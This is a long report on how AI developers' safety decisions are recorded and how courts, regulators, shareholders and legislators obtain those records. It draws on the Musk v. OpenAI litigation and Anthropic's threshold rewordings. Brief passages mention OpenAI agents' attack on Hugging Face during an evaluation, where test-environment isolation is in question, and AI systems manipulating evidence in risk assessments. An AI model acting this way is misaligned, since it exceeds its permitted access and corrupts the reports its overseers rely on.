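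The FTC can also order companies to provide information for a study under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, even if it doesn't suspect a violation. In 2024 it used this power to examine investments and partnerships in AI, and gave companies 45 days to respond. Its requests included information the companies had provided to other governments in connection with inquiries into those topics. In a similar order on safety, the FTC could ask a developer for its copy of a Model Report sent to the EU's AI Office. The EU's confidentiality rules restrict what European officials may disclose, but wouldn't by themselves prevent the company from handing over its copy.

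Even under these powers, a company can withhold privileged legal advice, which may include a lawyer's view of what an ambiguous clause means. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, such advice could be the earliest record of OpenAI's interpretation, and OpenAI would have to decide whether to waive privilege to use it as evidence.

The public may not see much of what the FTC collects. Federal law exempts companies' responses to these demands from freedom-of-information requests, so a sign-off the agency obtained this way would probably become public only if the FTC used it in a lawsuit or described it in a settlement.

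## When do the records reach courts, shareholders and legislators?

Courts can force a developer to hand over private messages, diaries and memos that no safety framework mentions, and much of this material can become public. Shareholders of a Delaware company can inspect a narrower set of records, mostly the board's. Legislators can ask for almost anything, but may face a long dispute if the company refuses. All three usually see the records well after the decision. For example, Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023 came before a jury in the spring of 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company.

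### What the parties to a lawsuit must keep and hand over

In an American civil case, each side can demand documents from the other before trial, in a stage called discovery. In federal court, the documents must be relevant to a claim or defence, and the burden of producing them must be proportionate to the case, but they don't have to be admissible at trial. Each side can also question witnesses under oath in a deposition. If one side wants to question a company as a whole, the company must choose someone to speak for it and prepare that person.

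A party must preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, which usually means suspending routine deletion. If electronic records are permanently lost because the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, a federal judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. The judge can tell the jury to presume the records were unfavourable, or decide the case against the party, only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of them.

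Since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI states a retention period in its framework, this duty may be the strongest protection for a sign-off. OpenAI now has to preserve records relevant to California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack and to the FTC's investigation. But the duty doesn't cover records deleted before it began. If a customer sued the developer in the imaginary release two years after the launch, her lawyers could demand the evidence report with the 72 per cent score and the chief executive's emails about the 180-day deadline. If the company had routinely deleted those emails after a year, before anyone expected a lawsuit, it would normally face no penalty.

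Legal privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers that were made to obtain legal advice. It does not cover the underlying facts, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). A lawyer's advice on whether a release complies with a framework may be privileged, while the test scores she considered are not. Giving a lawyer a copy of an existing memo doesn't make the memo privileged.

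Parties to a lawsuit often exchange sensitive documents under a confidentiality order, but once they file those documents with the court, they need a good reason to keep them from the public. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California denied most of two requests to seal filings in Musk's case and let Musk redact a single sentence.

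### Sutskever's two memos

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich themselves. Altman's dismissal was not the main subject of the suit, but MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025) reports that Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered OpenAI in July 2025 to produce documents about it because he considered them relevant.

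Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and one of the directors who dismissed Altman, gave a deposition that October. He confirmed under oath that he had sent a 52-page memo critical of Altman to the three independent directors as a disappearing email because he worried it would leak. He said he had not sent it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions disappear. These answers come from the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, selected pages that a user of the LessWrong forum copied out. The pages became public even though Sutskever's side had designated the deposition highly confidential.

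The memo survived even though the email was meant to disappear, and Musk's lawyers showed it to Sutskever as Exhibit 19. Sutskever had also written a memo about Brockman, and he testified that his lawyers had a copy. His lawyer told him not to reveal what he had learned from counsel about who else had copies. She also argued that Musk's side had known about the Brockman memo and never asked for it.

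Hixson ordered Sutskever to produce the Brockman memo. According to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025), he reasoned that the public knew only that the memo was self-deleting, so Musk's lawyers had no basis to know they could obtain it. Hixson later declined Musk's request for contempt proceedings against Sutskever because his first order had set no firm deadline. He instead gave Sutskever until 5 November unless the district court granted a stay, according to the technology news site CTech. At the end of October, Gonzalez Rogers upheld the order and noted that the board had reviewed the memo before dismissing Altman, MLex (2025) reported. The deadline fell five weeks after the deposition, although Sutskever's lawyers already had a copy.

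Sutskever said he feared a leak, which is different from trying to keep evidence from a court. OpenAI accused Musk of the latter in a separate lawsuit brought by his companies. In a February 2026 filing, it alleged that the companies used disappearing messages to avoid preserving relevant documents before that litigation (OpenAI, 2026). This is one party's allegation about its opponent, but records can be lost this way at any company that makes decisions in disappearing messages.

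### What the trial disclosed about safety reviews

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had said the 2023 model GPT-4 Turbo didn't need a review by the deployment safety board, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. That board, a joint one with Microsoft, had not approved the GPT-4 test in India beforehand. Altman had not yet testified when Big Technology published the article.

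Sutskever covered the same episode in his memo, accusing Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought of the safety board's role. But at his deposition he said he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board, or whether Altman had supported or opposed a review. His information came from Murati, and he had not checked it with Kwon. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in such matters.

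The memo is good evidence of what the directors read before they dismissed Altman, but much weaker evidence of what happened to GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever got most or all of its screenshots from Murati. He suggested people for the directors to interview, but didn't know whether anyone had spoken to them. He also thought the directors had rushed the dismissal because they were inexperienced. A dated entry in the safety board's minutes would be much better evidence of whether that board reviewed the model than the memo's 52 pages of screenshots about a disagreement between executives.

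Several witnesses, including former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, described concerns about Altman's truthfulness, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). Jurors also heard from Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee. She suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission, as did both a charities expert and a director who had voted to dismiss Altman, the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported.

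The legal question limited what jurors could learn about safety. They had to consider whether OpenAI had broken commitments to Musk as a donor, and whether he had sued in time. Gonzalez Rogers made clear she didn't want a debate about the dangers of AI. She allowed Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, to testify about AI's risks and companies' incentives to pursue it anyway, but excluded his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic. Russell had offered no opinion on OpenAI's specific safety practices, so his evidence could not help the jury judge a particular release.

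She also excluded social media posts in which a former executive gave his reasons for leaving OpenAI, because they were hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered as proof of what they assert. The posts were already public, so historians and others can still read and weigh them, though a jury may never see them.

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. The trial lasted three weeks and included hundreds of exhibits, but the case produced no finding on whether Altman had misled his directors or bypassed a safety review.

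The papers may still be useful in other cases. Brockman's private journal came to light through Musk's suit, and in March 2026 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang granted a request for it from plaintiffs in copyright litigation against OpenAI, according to *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026), a post on the AI lawsuit blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Two months later she ordered OpenAI to produce depositions from the Musk case, including those of Altman and Brockman, because they might reveal inconsistencies about OpenAI's commercial use of copyrighted works (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026)).

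Questioning OpenAI through its chosen representative worked less well. In the March ruling, Wang found that the company had not properly prepared him, and that his answers and the lawyers' objections had frustrated the examination. Even a company that produces every requested document may send a witness who can't explain them.

### Did the WilmerHale review produce a written report?

After Altman returned, OpenAI's new board formed a special committee, with Bret Taylor and Larry Summers as members, to investigate his removal. The committee hired the law firm WilmerHale. The investigation included dozens of interviews, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024). In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, which attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust rather than concerns about product safety.

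The newsletter Tech Brew, drawing on an article in the *New Yorker*, reported that the investigation did not produce a written report. The court papers are consistent with this account but don't prove it. When Musk asked the judge to exclude evidence about the review, the attached exhibits were board resolutions, a press release, emails about media coverage and a social media post by Murati. A full report would have been an obvious addition, but OpenAI might have withheld one as privileged. The evidence that no report was written is much weaker than the evidence for the disappearing email, which its sender confirmed under oath.

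Tech Brew doesn't explain the lack of a written report, and the usual reasons may not apply here. A client may prefer an oral briefing because an opponent could obtain a written report if the privilege failed, because it wants answers quickly, or because it wants to protect the people interviewed. If the lawyers did report only orally, anyone who wants to know how they weighed the evidence has to rely on the published summary, the memories of those briefed, and any surviving interview notes.

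Musk argued that OpenAI was disclosing privileged material selectively, a common complaint when a company publicises its lawyers' favourable conclusion but withholds the work behind it. Courts can respond by ordering the company to disclose more on the same subject. Gonzalez Rogers instead let OpenAI's witnesses tell the jury only that the company had consulted lawyers about the dismissal, not that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation. She reasoned that anything more would require a "mini-trial" on the investigation itself. Her ruling stopped OpenAI from relying on a review that Musk couldn't test, but it also meant that nobody could establish at trial whether the review was any good.

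### What shareholders may inspect

Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law gives shareholders a right to inspect certain company records without first suing over suspected wrongdoing. The right is much narrower than a director's. A shareholder must have a proper purpose, meaning one reasonably related to their interest as a shareholder. Curiosity about a model does not qualify, but investigating possible mismanagement does if the shareholder can show a credible basis for suspecting it.

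Delaware's Supreme Court sometimes allowed shareholders to see emails as well as formal papers. In *KT4 Partners v. Palantir* (2019), it ruled that a company that conducted important business by email couldn't limit a shareholder to formal board documents. In March 2025, Delaware amended section 220 to list the records it covers. The list includes the company's charter and bylaws, recent financial statements, minutes of the board and its committees, materials given to directors in connection with their decisions, and questionnaires about directors' independence.

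A shareholder must now describe the purpose of the request and the records sought with reasonable particularity, and the records must specifically relate to that purpose. The company can redact unrelated passages and impose reasonable limits on how the shareholder uses or shares the rest.

The amendments left two ways to get other records. If the company has no minutes or certain other formal papers, the Court of Chancery can order it to produce their functional equivalent, which might be emails. The court can also order the company to produce specific additional records if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that those records are necessary and essential. The table applies these rules to decision records.

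| Record | Can a shareholder inspect it under section 220? |
|---|---|
| Minutes of a board meeting about a release | Yes, with a proper purpose |
| Risk Report that the board votes to approve | Yes, as material for a board decision |
| Risk Report sent to the board only for information | Disputable, because the board may have taken no action on it |
| Chief executive's sign-off that never went to the board | Not ordinarily |
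| Staff emails about a safeguard | Only through one of the two exceptions |

An Anthropic shareholder would have the clearest claim to a Risk Report in the exceptional case where marginal risk analysis requires a board vote. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could also use section 220, because it holds shares. Its trustees have no express right to the quarterly updates on suspected breaches, but they could seek records to help them decide whether to keep a director, a purpose closely related to the Trust's interest as a shareholder. If Anthropic refused them the updates, they could still ask for minutes of the meetings at which directors discussed complaints about suspected breaches.

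OpenAI's investors own shares in the business, so they could ask for minutes of its board but probably not for those of the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the OpenAI Foundation. They also could not ordinarily get the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning unless it went to the company's directors for a decision.

Even limited records can support a serious case, because what directors never discussed can sometimes be as informative as what they approved. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the case about contaminated ice cream, the shareholder had used section 220 to obtain board minutes that did not mention the hygiene warnings.

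### What legislators can request or compel

A member of the US Congress can ask a company for any document, but the company has no general duty to answer. A committee with the necessary authority can issue a subpoena if the request serves a legitimate legislative purpose, such as considering a new law. The Senate can ask a federal court to enforce its subpoena against a private company, or refer a refusal to prosecutors as contempt. Destroying papers to obstruct a congressional inquiry is a crime.

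A Senate committee could ask how a developer's advisory group works even if nobody has been harmed, because legislators don't have to show that a document would help prove a legal claim. Committees have traditionally maintained that they can decide whether to respect a claim of legal privilege, but the Supreme Court observed in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020) that recipients of congressional subpoenas have long been understood to keep such privileges. Committees and companies often negotiate over which documents staff may read and whether they may take copies.

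Australian parliamentary committees can also summon witnesses and require documents. They have much less practical power over people and documents outside Australia, so they may depend on an American company's cooperation or on the records its local staff hold. A company can ask a committee to take evidence privately, and the committee decides what to publish. Disclosing private evidence without permission can be an offence.

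Both the US Senate and the Australian parliament took up incidents involving OpenAI's agents in 2026. The published reports on the Hugging Face attack described the agents' conduct in detail, so legislators could concentrate on the people responsible and ask who approved the evaluation, what that person had read about the isolation of the test environment, and whether anyone had objected. Even a detailed technical chronology from a company would not answer those questions.

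The public record of an inquiry can also understate what legislators received, because staff may have read confidential papers that the committee never published. Neither a request for papers nor public silence about them shows whether a company produced them. The committees' own letters, published answers and lists of confidential evidence are the best sources for what OpenAI supplied.

### Late access and the incentive to write less

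Planned access gives outsiders the documents a company expected them to read. Litigation can reach private ones, such as Brockman's journal, which no framework or AI law would have sent to an evaluator. An opposing lawyer can also question a witness about the difference between what he wrote and what he knew, as OpenAI's lawyer did with Sutskever's memo. Invited reviewers can ask hard questions, but they seldom question a former chief scientist for hours under oath.

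Hixson ordered OpenAI to produce the papers about the dismissal 20 months after it happened, and the trial began nine months after that. Both came far too late to influence the decisions at issue. Had the papers concerned an unsafe release, customers might have used the model throughout that time and moved to its successor before a jury saw any of the papers.

The prospect of such a trial can also discourage people from writing things down. An employee who expects an opponent to read her objection aloud in court may prefer to raise it in conversation, and company lawyers may encourage her to. This hurts, among others, colleagues who need the written objection long before any lawsuit, for instance to decide whether they can safely loosen a filter.

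Keeping no record also carries legal risks, as Blue Bell's directors found. A company accused of recklessness will want to show that someone considered the danger before proceeding, and a dated note is better evidence of that than testimony prepared with lawyers years later. The imaginary chief executive could write in one sentence that she allowed 180 days because the laboratory was busy. A jury might find the reason inadequate, but without the note she would also have to persuade them that she hadn't invented it afterwards.

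## Do the records preserve the reasoning when staff leave?

The records preserve some of the reasoning. Anyone can look up Anthropic's rules for a given date, and Anthropic sometimes explains why it changed them. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises to keep a record of its staff's arguments, including the wordings they tried and dropped. The people in charge of this work have changed at both companies, and outsiders can't tell whether those who left knew reasons that nobody had written down.

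### What a successor needs

Suppose two years after the imaginary release, the chief executive and both biologists have left. A product team asks the new head of safety to loosen the filter on biology questions because it keeps blocking legitimate researchers.

A new staff member first needs to know what question her predecessors decided. For example, they may have judged that a model was safe enough to sell with a filter. If she finds only the word "approved" in the record, she might think they had found the model harmless, which would be a good reason to loosen the filter.

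She also needs to know what they rejected. They might have considered lifting the filter for verified researchers, then dropped the idea because the company couldn't verify anyone. If the company can do that now, the idea may solve her problem. If they instead dropped it because a tester had easily posed as a researcher, it probably won't.

The record has to include the doubts about the evidence as well as the evidence. Suppose a later model scores 69 per cent on a single attempt. It is stronger than the old model, which scored 66 per cent on one attempt and reached 72 only with the best of eight. A successor who knew only the 72 per cent figure would think the new model was weaker. The worried biologist's dissent also gives the successor a place to start. The biologist thought novices fail at troubleshooting, so the successor can check whether anyone has tested this since.

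She also needs to know how her predecessors interpreted vague clauses. They may have decided that a model gives novices "meaningful" help only if the novices could not get the same help from a textbook. If she unknowingly applies a stricter reading, she will treat two equally dangerous models differently. Finally, she needs the conditions for reopening the decision, such as a laboratory study in which novices succeed, so that she can check whether any has been met before she reopens the whole argument.

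Anthropic's Risk Reports and OpenAI's written justifications should contain much of the evidence behind a decision, and OpenAI's justifications should also state the conditions attached to it. Neither company expressly requires anyone to record which options were rejected or how a vague clause was interpreted.

### Who has held the posts

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, was its Responsible Scaling Officer under the first version of the policy. Another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, replaced him under the second version, which took effect in October 2024, according to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools. Kaplan still held the post in December 2025, when Anthropic published its procedure for reporting breaches. The July 2026 policy describes the officer's duties but doesn't name the officer.

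McCandlish stayed at Anthropic, and in November 2026 he publicly answered METR's conclusions about automated research. Kaplan could therefore have asked him what an old clause meant.

OpenAI has had more changes in who leads its Preparedness team. Aleksander Mądry of MIT led it from 2023, and OpenAI later moved him to work on AI reasoning, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*. The Hans India's *OpenAI Appoints Dylan Scandinaro as Head of Preparedness to Strengthen AI Safety* dates the move to mid-2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela led the work next but had left the role by spring 2025, when OpenAI was spreading the work across several teams. OpenAI did not publicly announce either change.

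OpenAI was advertising for a new head of preparedness in December 2025 (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*). Sam Altman announced on 3 February 2026 that Dylan Scandinaro had the job (post reproduced in VOI's *OpenAI Hires Former Anthropic Employee as Head of Preparedness*).

That July, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team that month. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

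OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex two days after Altman's announcement, and OpenAI's defence in the dispute over that release depended on what one clause of the April 2025 framework was intended to mean. Mint reports that Scandinaro, the new head of preparedness, was at Google DeepMind when OpenAI published the framework and then worked at Anthropic. He therefore had to rely on colleagues or documents to learn the clause's intended meaning. Others who had worked on the text may still have been at OpenAI, and the Safety Advisory Group took part in the decision, so the turnover doesn't show that OpenAI had forgotten what the clause meant.

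The people entitled to read the records change too. Anthropic announced that Tino Cuéllar, who became a trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust in January 2026, has since stepped down to join the company. His replacement can read the old Risk Reports but may find no minutes of the briefings Cuéllar attended.

### Three wordings of one threshold

Anthropic defined its threshold for automated AI research three times in 2026. An outsider can reconstruct much of the reasoning from what the company published.

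Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, contains the first definition. A model reached the threshold if Anthropic determined that it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

Readers pointed out that this was unclear. Anthropic explained in April that it could mean doubling the rate at which AI's overall capabilities improve or doubling researchers' productivity, and said it had meant the first. The two can be very different. If researchers work twice as fast but still have to queue for the same computers, progress may barely speed up.

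The second definition, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), took effect on 2 April, and its threshold can be met in two ways. The first is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. For this, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, so that the trend could lead to still faster progress.

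In a footnote, "double" means fitting two normal years of gains into one. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate would then give 9 × 9, or an 81-fold gain, in one year.

The third definition is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. It keeps both routes but makes the second harder to satisfy. The rate must now be double both the expected rate without AI and the fastest rate Anthropic has observed, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed significantly. Even faster progress must now seem "likely", whereas previously it only had to be possible.

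Suppose capabilities improved by 10 points a year between 2018 and 2024, the fastest pace before AI began to help researchers. Chips then become scarce, so researchers would manage only 5 points a year without AI. With its help, they still manage 10.

| Wording | What Anthropic compares | Has the pace doubled in the example? |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3.0, February | Progress in one year with two years of progress from 2018–2024 | No, if "progress" means capabilities; possibly, if it means researchers' productivity |
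| Version 3.1, April | The actual rate with the expected rate without AI | Yes: 10 is double 5 |
| Version 3.4, July | The actual rate with that expected rate and with the fastest earlier rate | No: 10 is double 5 but only equal to the earlier 10 |

In its July change log, Anthropic said a model would not cross the threshold if progress were constant or slowing, even if it were dramatically faster than it would be without advanced AI tools. If AI's contribution only offset whatever was slowing progress, the pace might well hold steady rather than accelerate. The threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. Anthropic admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

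This is a good explanation, and a successor who read it would know how to decide a case the definition doesn't mention. Anthropic doesn't always explain its changes this well. In May it also rewrote its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old threshold covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new one covers models that can substitute for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, and it requires only damage comparable to COVID-19. Anthropic's only explanation was that the new version would "better track the threat model of concern".

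### What only an internal record could show

Even the July explanation doesn't cover how Anthropic arrived at the new definition. Anthropic wrote in the change log that the issues had "come up in discussion", but did not record who raised them or whether anyone objected. Someone may have argued that the threshold should catch a model that keeps progress going at full speed despite serious obstacles. If so, a successor should know who argued this and how colleagues answered.

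The notes also don't explain the numbers. Anthropic chose a factor of five for the cost of replacing its researchers, and three generations of models for the earlier rate. It may have tried two generations and found that one unusual model distorted the result. If so, a successor who doesn't know this might simplify the rule and restore the version that failed. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to explain changes to their frameworks, but they can explain the final text without mentioning abandoned drafts.

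Anthropic also described the April change in two slightly different ways. On its updates page, it said the edits did not significantly change the policy's substance. In the policy's change log, it described them as mostly clarifications but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the research threshold. Drafting notes could show which changes the authors considered substantive.

A successor would also need a list of the models that staff had judged under each wording. In February, for example, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 against an older threshold, for models able to fully automate entry-level AI research. The July definition adds conditions to the April one, so a model that fell short under the April definition would also fall short under the July one on the same evidence, but a model that fell short only under the July definition might have crossed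 the April threshold.

The policy doesn't give a figure for the fastest earlier rate. When METR estimated in November that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, anyone applying the July definition needed Anthropic's figure to know whether METR and Anthropic were using the same baseline. If the person who calculated Anthropic's figure has left, a note of the method would be more useful than the figure itself.

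Anthropic made the threshold harder to reach one week before 15 July. METR judged that, as of that date, Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic may simply have noticed a flaw in the definition, but it may also have noticed that a model was getting close. One consequence of crossing the threshold is a possible delay in development. Anthropic has promised to delay as needed if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to develop one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. Anthropic may well have a dated memo describing the flaw, written before anyone had the relevant test results, which would support the innocent explanation.

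### The dispute over a promised pause

Anthropic's February rewrite of its safety policy led to an argument about what the company had promised in earlier versions. Critics accused the company of abandoning a commitment to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. One recalled that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy made this commitment binding. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of it.

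Holden Karnofsky remembered the policy's purpose differently. He worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on Anthropic's policy. When version 3.0 came out, he wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal. He had wanted the policies to push companies to build safeguards, give lawmakers tested practices to draw on, and help people agree about the risks. He wished the original had not implied a unilateral commitment so strongly. He was also surprised at how few specifics he had seen about who promised what to whom.

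The critics are largely right about what Anthropic had promised. In its earlier policies, Anthropic said it would not train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, which GovAI reads as a commitment to pause. In the introduction to version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that its previous policy had required safeguards "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

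The 2025 version did, however, include a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor was passing a threshold without equivalent protection and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic left this exception out of its summary a year later, so a successor who relied on the summary would get the old rule slightly wrong.

The published texts can't show what the people who adopted the first version intended. Karnofsky thought that colleagues had understood its goals differently from the start, so both sides may be remembering honestly. METR's introduction to such policies had suggested a clause for a company whose rivals rushed ahead, so the drafters probably knew of the option. Minutes from 2023 could show whether the board discussed it. If directors considered a broad exception and rejected it, that would be strong evidence that they meant the promise to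 hold even if competitors didn't follow. If nobody raised the subject, people could easily have approved the same sentence with different ideas of what it required.

### Would complete logs solve the problem?

Anthropic's plan to log all critical AI development would help a successor work out what happened. For example, if she suspected that someone had reworded a threshold after seeing a test result, she could compare the dates of the test and the edit.

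The logs may not contain the reasons for decisions. Anthropic doesn't specify whether "critical AI-development activities" include meetings, messages or drafts of the policy itself. If the logs cover only code and training runs, they will contain nothing about the July rewording. Even broad logs would miss corridor conversations, and might miss anything sent by disappearing email.

If Anthropic did keep the messages, an AI model could search years of them in minutes. Mythos 5 has already had access to internal Slack channels to review a risk assessment. A model might find the message in which someone first proposed using three generations of models. It might also find several people giving different reasons and combine them into a plausible explanation that none of them held. In the same part of its policy, Anthropic warns that AI systems at this level might do much of the analysis behind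 risk assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence. A successor should therefore use a model's summary to find the original messages, then read them herself.

Written arguments can influence later decisions in a way that logs probably can't. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its protections against the misuse of its models for weapons, and staff wrote a report on why they believed these met the company's standard. Karnofsky, who worked on it, recalled that when colleagues later considered changing a filter or exempting a customer, someone often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. This is a believable account of how a document can make people think before they undo a decision, but it is weak evidence because he is describing the benefits of his own work.

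### Research on organisational memory

Researchers have measured how quickly organisations lose what they have learned, mostly in manufacturing. In 1990, Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple studied the 16 American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. The yards all built to a standard design, so the researchers could compare their output after allowing for differences in labour and equipment. They treated a yard's experience as a stock that grew with each ship and shrank by a fixed proportion each month. In the version that best fitted the data, a yard kept about 75 per cent of its stock from one month to the next, so after a year without production it would have about 3 per cent (0.75¹²) left.

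The yards may have lost knowledge much more slowly than that. In 2007, Peter Thompson used new data on the Liberty ships to estimate a loss of only about 4 to 6 per cent a month, which would leave roughly half or more after a year. Argote and her colleagues found no significant effect of staff turnover on the yards' productivity, and suggested that the work was standardised enough for new people to pick it up.

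The percentages don't apply to AI companies. Shipbuilders learn by repeating a task, and their forgetting appears as extra hours per ship. An AI company may interpret a threshold only once, and if the reasons for that interpretation are lost, nobody can measure the loss in output. The result on turnover is more relevant because it suggests that the number of people who have left is a poor measure of how much knowledge a company has lost.

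The loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 is a closer parallel to decisions about frontier AI safety, because engineers had to judge an uncertain danger and explain it to managers. Insulating foam had struck the shuttle's wing during launch. The accident investigation board found that Boeing engineers had assessed the damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles with a model called Crater. Boeing was moving this work from California to Houston, and the Houston team was doing it without supervision from the California team for the first time. The engineer who ran Crater had the required training but had used the model only twice before. He had doubts about applying it to such a large piece of foam, but did not consult his more experienced colleagues.

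All seven astronauts aboard the space shuttle Columbia died when it broke up on its return. The foam that had struck it was hundreds of times larger than the debris in the tests behind the model used to assess the damage. The engineers told managers this in the last line of a crowded slide whose title suggested that the test data were reassuring. The accident investigation board criticised NASA for relying on slides instead of technical reports.

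One accident can't show how often bad handovers cause harm, and the investigators had the benefit of hindsight. But AI developers could easily repeat both mistakes. A new officer may have every test result but not know that the test was never meant for a model this capable. A summary may include the crucial doubt where busy executives won't notice it.

Software researchers have tested more directly whether written reasons help. In 2006, Davide Falessi, Giovanni Cantone and Martin Becker ran an experiment in which 50 master's students revisited design decisions after a system's requirements changed. The students made significantly better decisions with a document explaining the original choices than without one, and took about as long.

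A 1996 study by Laurent Karsenty is less encouraging. He gave six designers the records of a past project and noted the questions they asked while trying to understand it. They asked most often about the reasons for the design, but the records answered only about 40 per cent of those questions. People recording their reasons apparently find it hard to predict what a stranger will want to know.

Both studies were small and involved ordinary design work, and the participants had less reason than staff at an AI developer to worry that an opposing lawyer might read their notes. The studies support writing down the reasons for a release, but they also suggest that a successor will still have questions after reading the whole file.

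### What nobody can write down

Much expert judgement is tacit: people can use it without being able to explain it fully. A tester who has worked with twenty models may suspect that a score is too low before she can say why. If the company requires her to record her reasons, she may write a tidy explanation that had little to do with her decision, which would mislead her successor. On this view, companies should put keeping experienced people ahead of paperwork.

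When experienced people leave, the most obvious way for a company to keep some of what they know is to have the old and new holders of a post overlap. The two could go through several borderline cases together, with the successor giving her answer before she hears what her predecessor decided. Where they disagree, they have probably found something the file doesn't explain, and they can add it while both are still there. A session like this on a large piece of debris might have helped the *Columbia* engineers.

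An index of precedents would help a new Responsible Scaling Officer after the previous one leaves. Each time an officer interpreted a clause, the index would list the date, the wording in force, the model, the interpretation and any objection. Someone who read how three officers applied the same clause to ten models could learn a pattern that none of them had stated, much as lawyers learn from decided cases. A reader could also reuse an old interpretation for a much more capable model without checking that it still applied, so each entry should include the conditions under which the officer would have decided differently.

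A company could easily test whether its files preserve the reasoning behind a decision. It could give the file to an employee who had no part in the decision, then ask her why the company went ahead and what would lead it to reverse course. The people who made the decision could check her answers, as long as the company runs the test before they leave.
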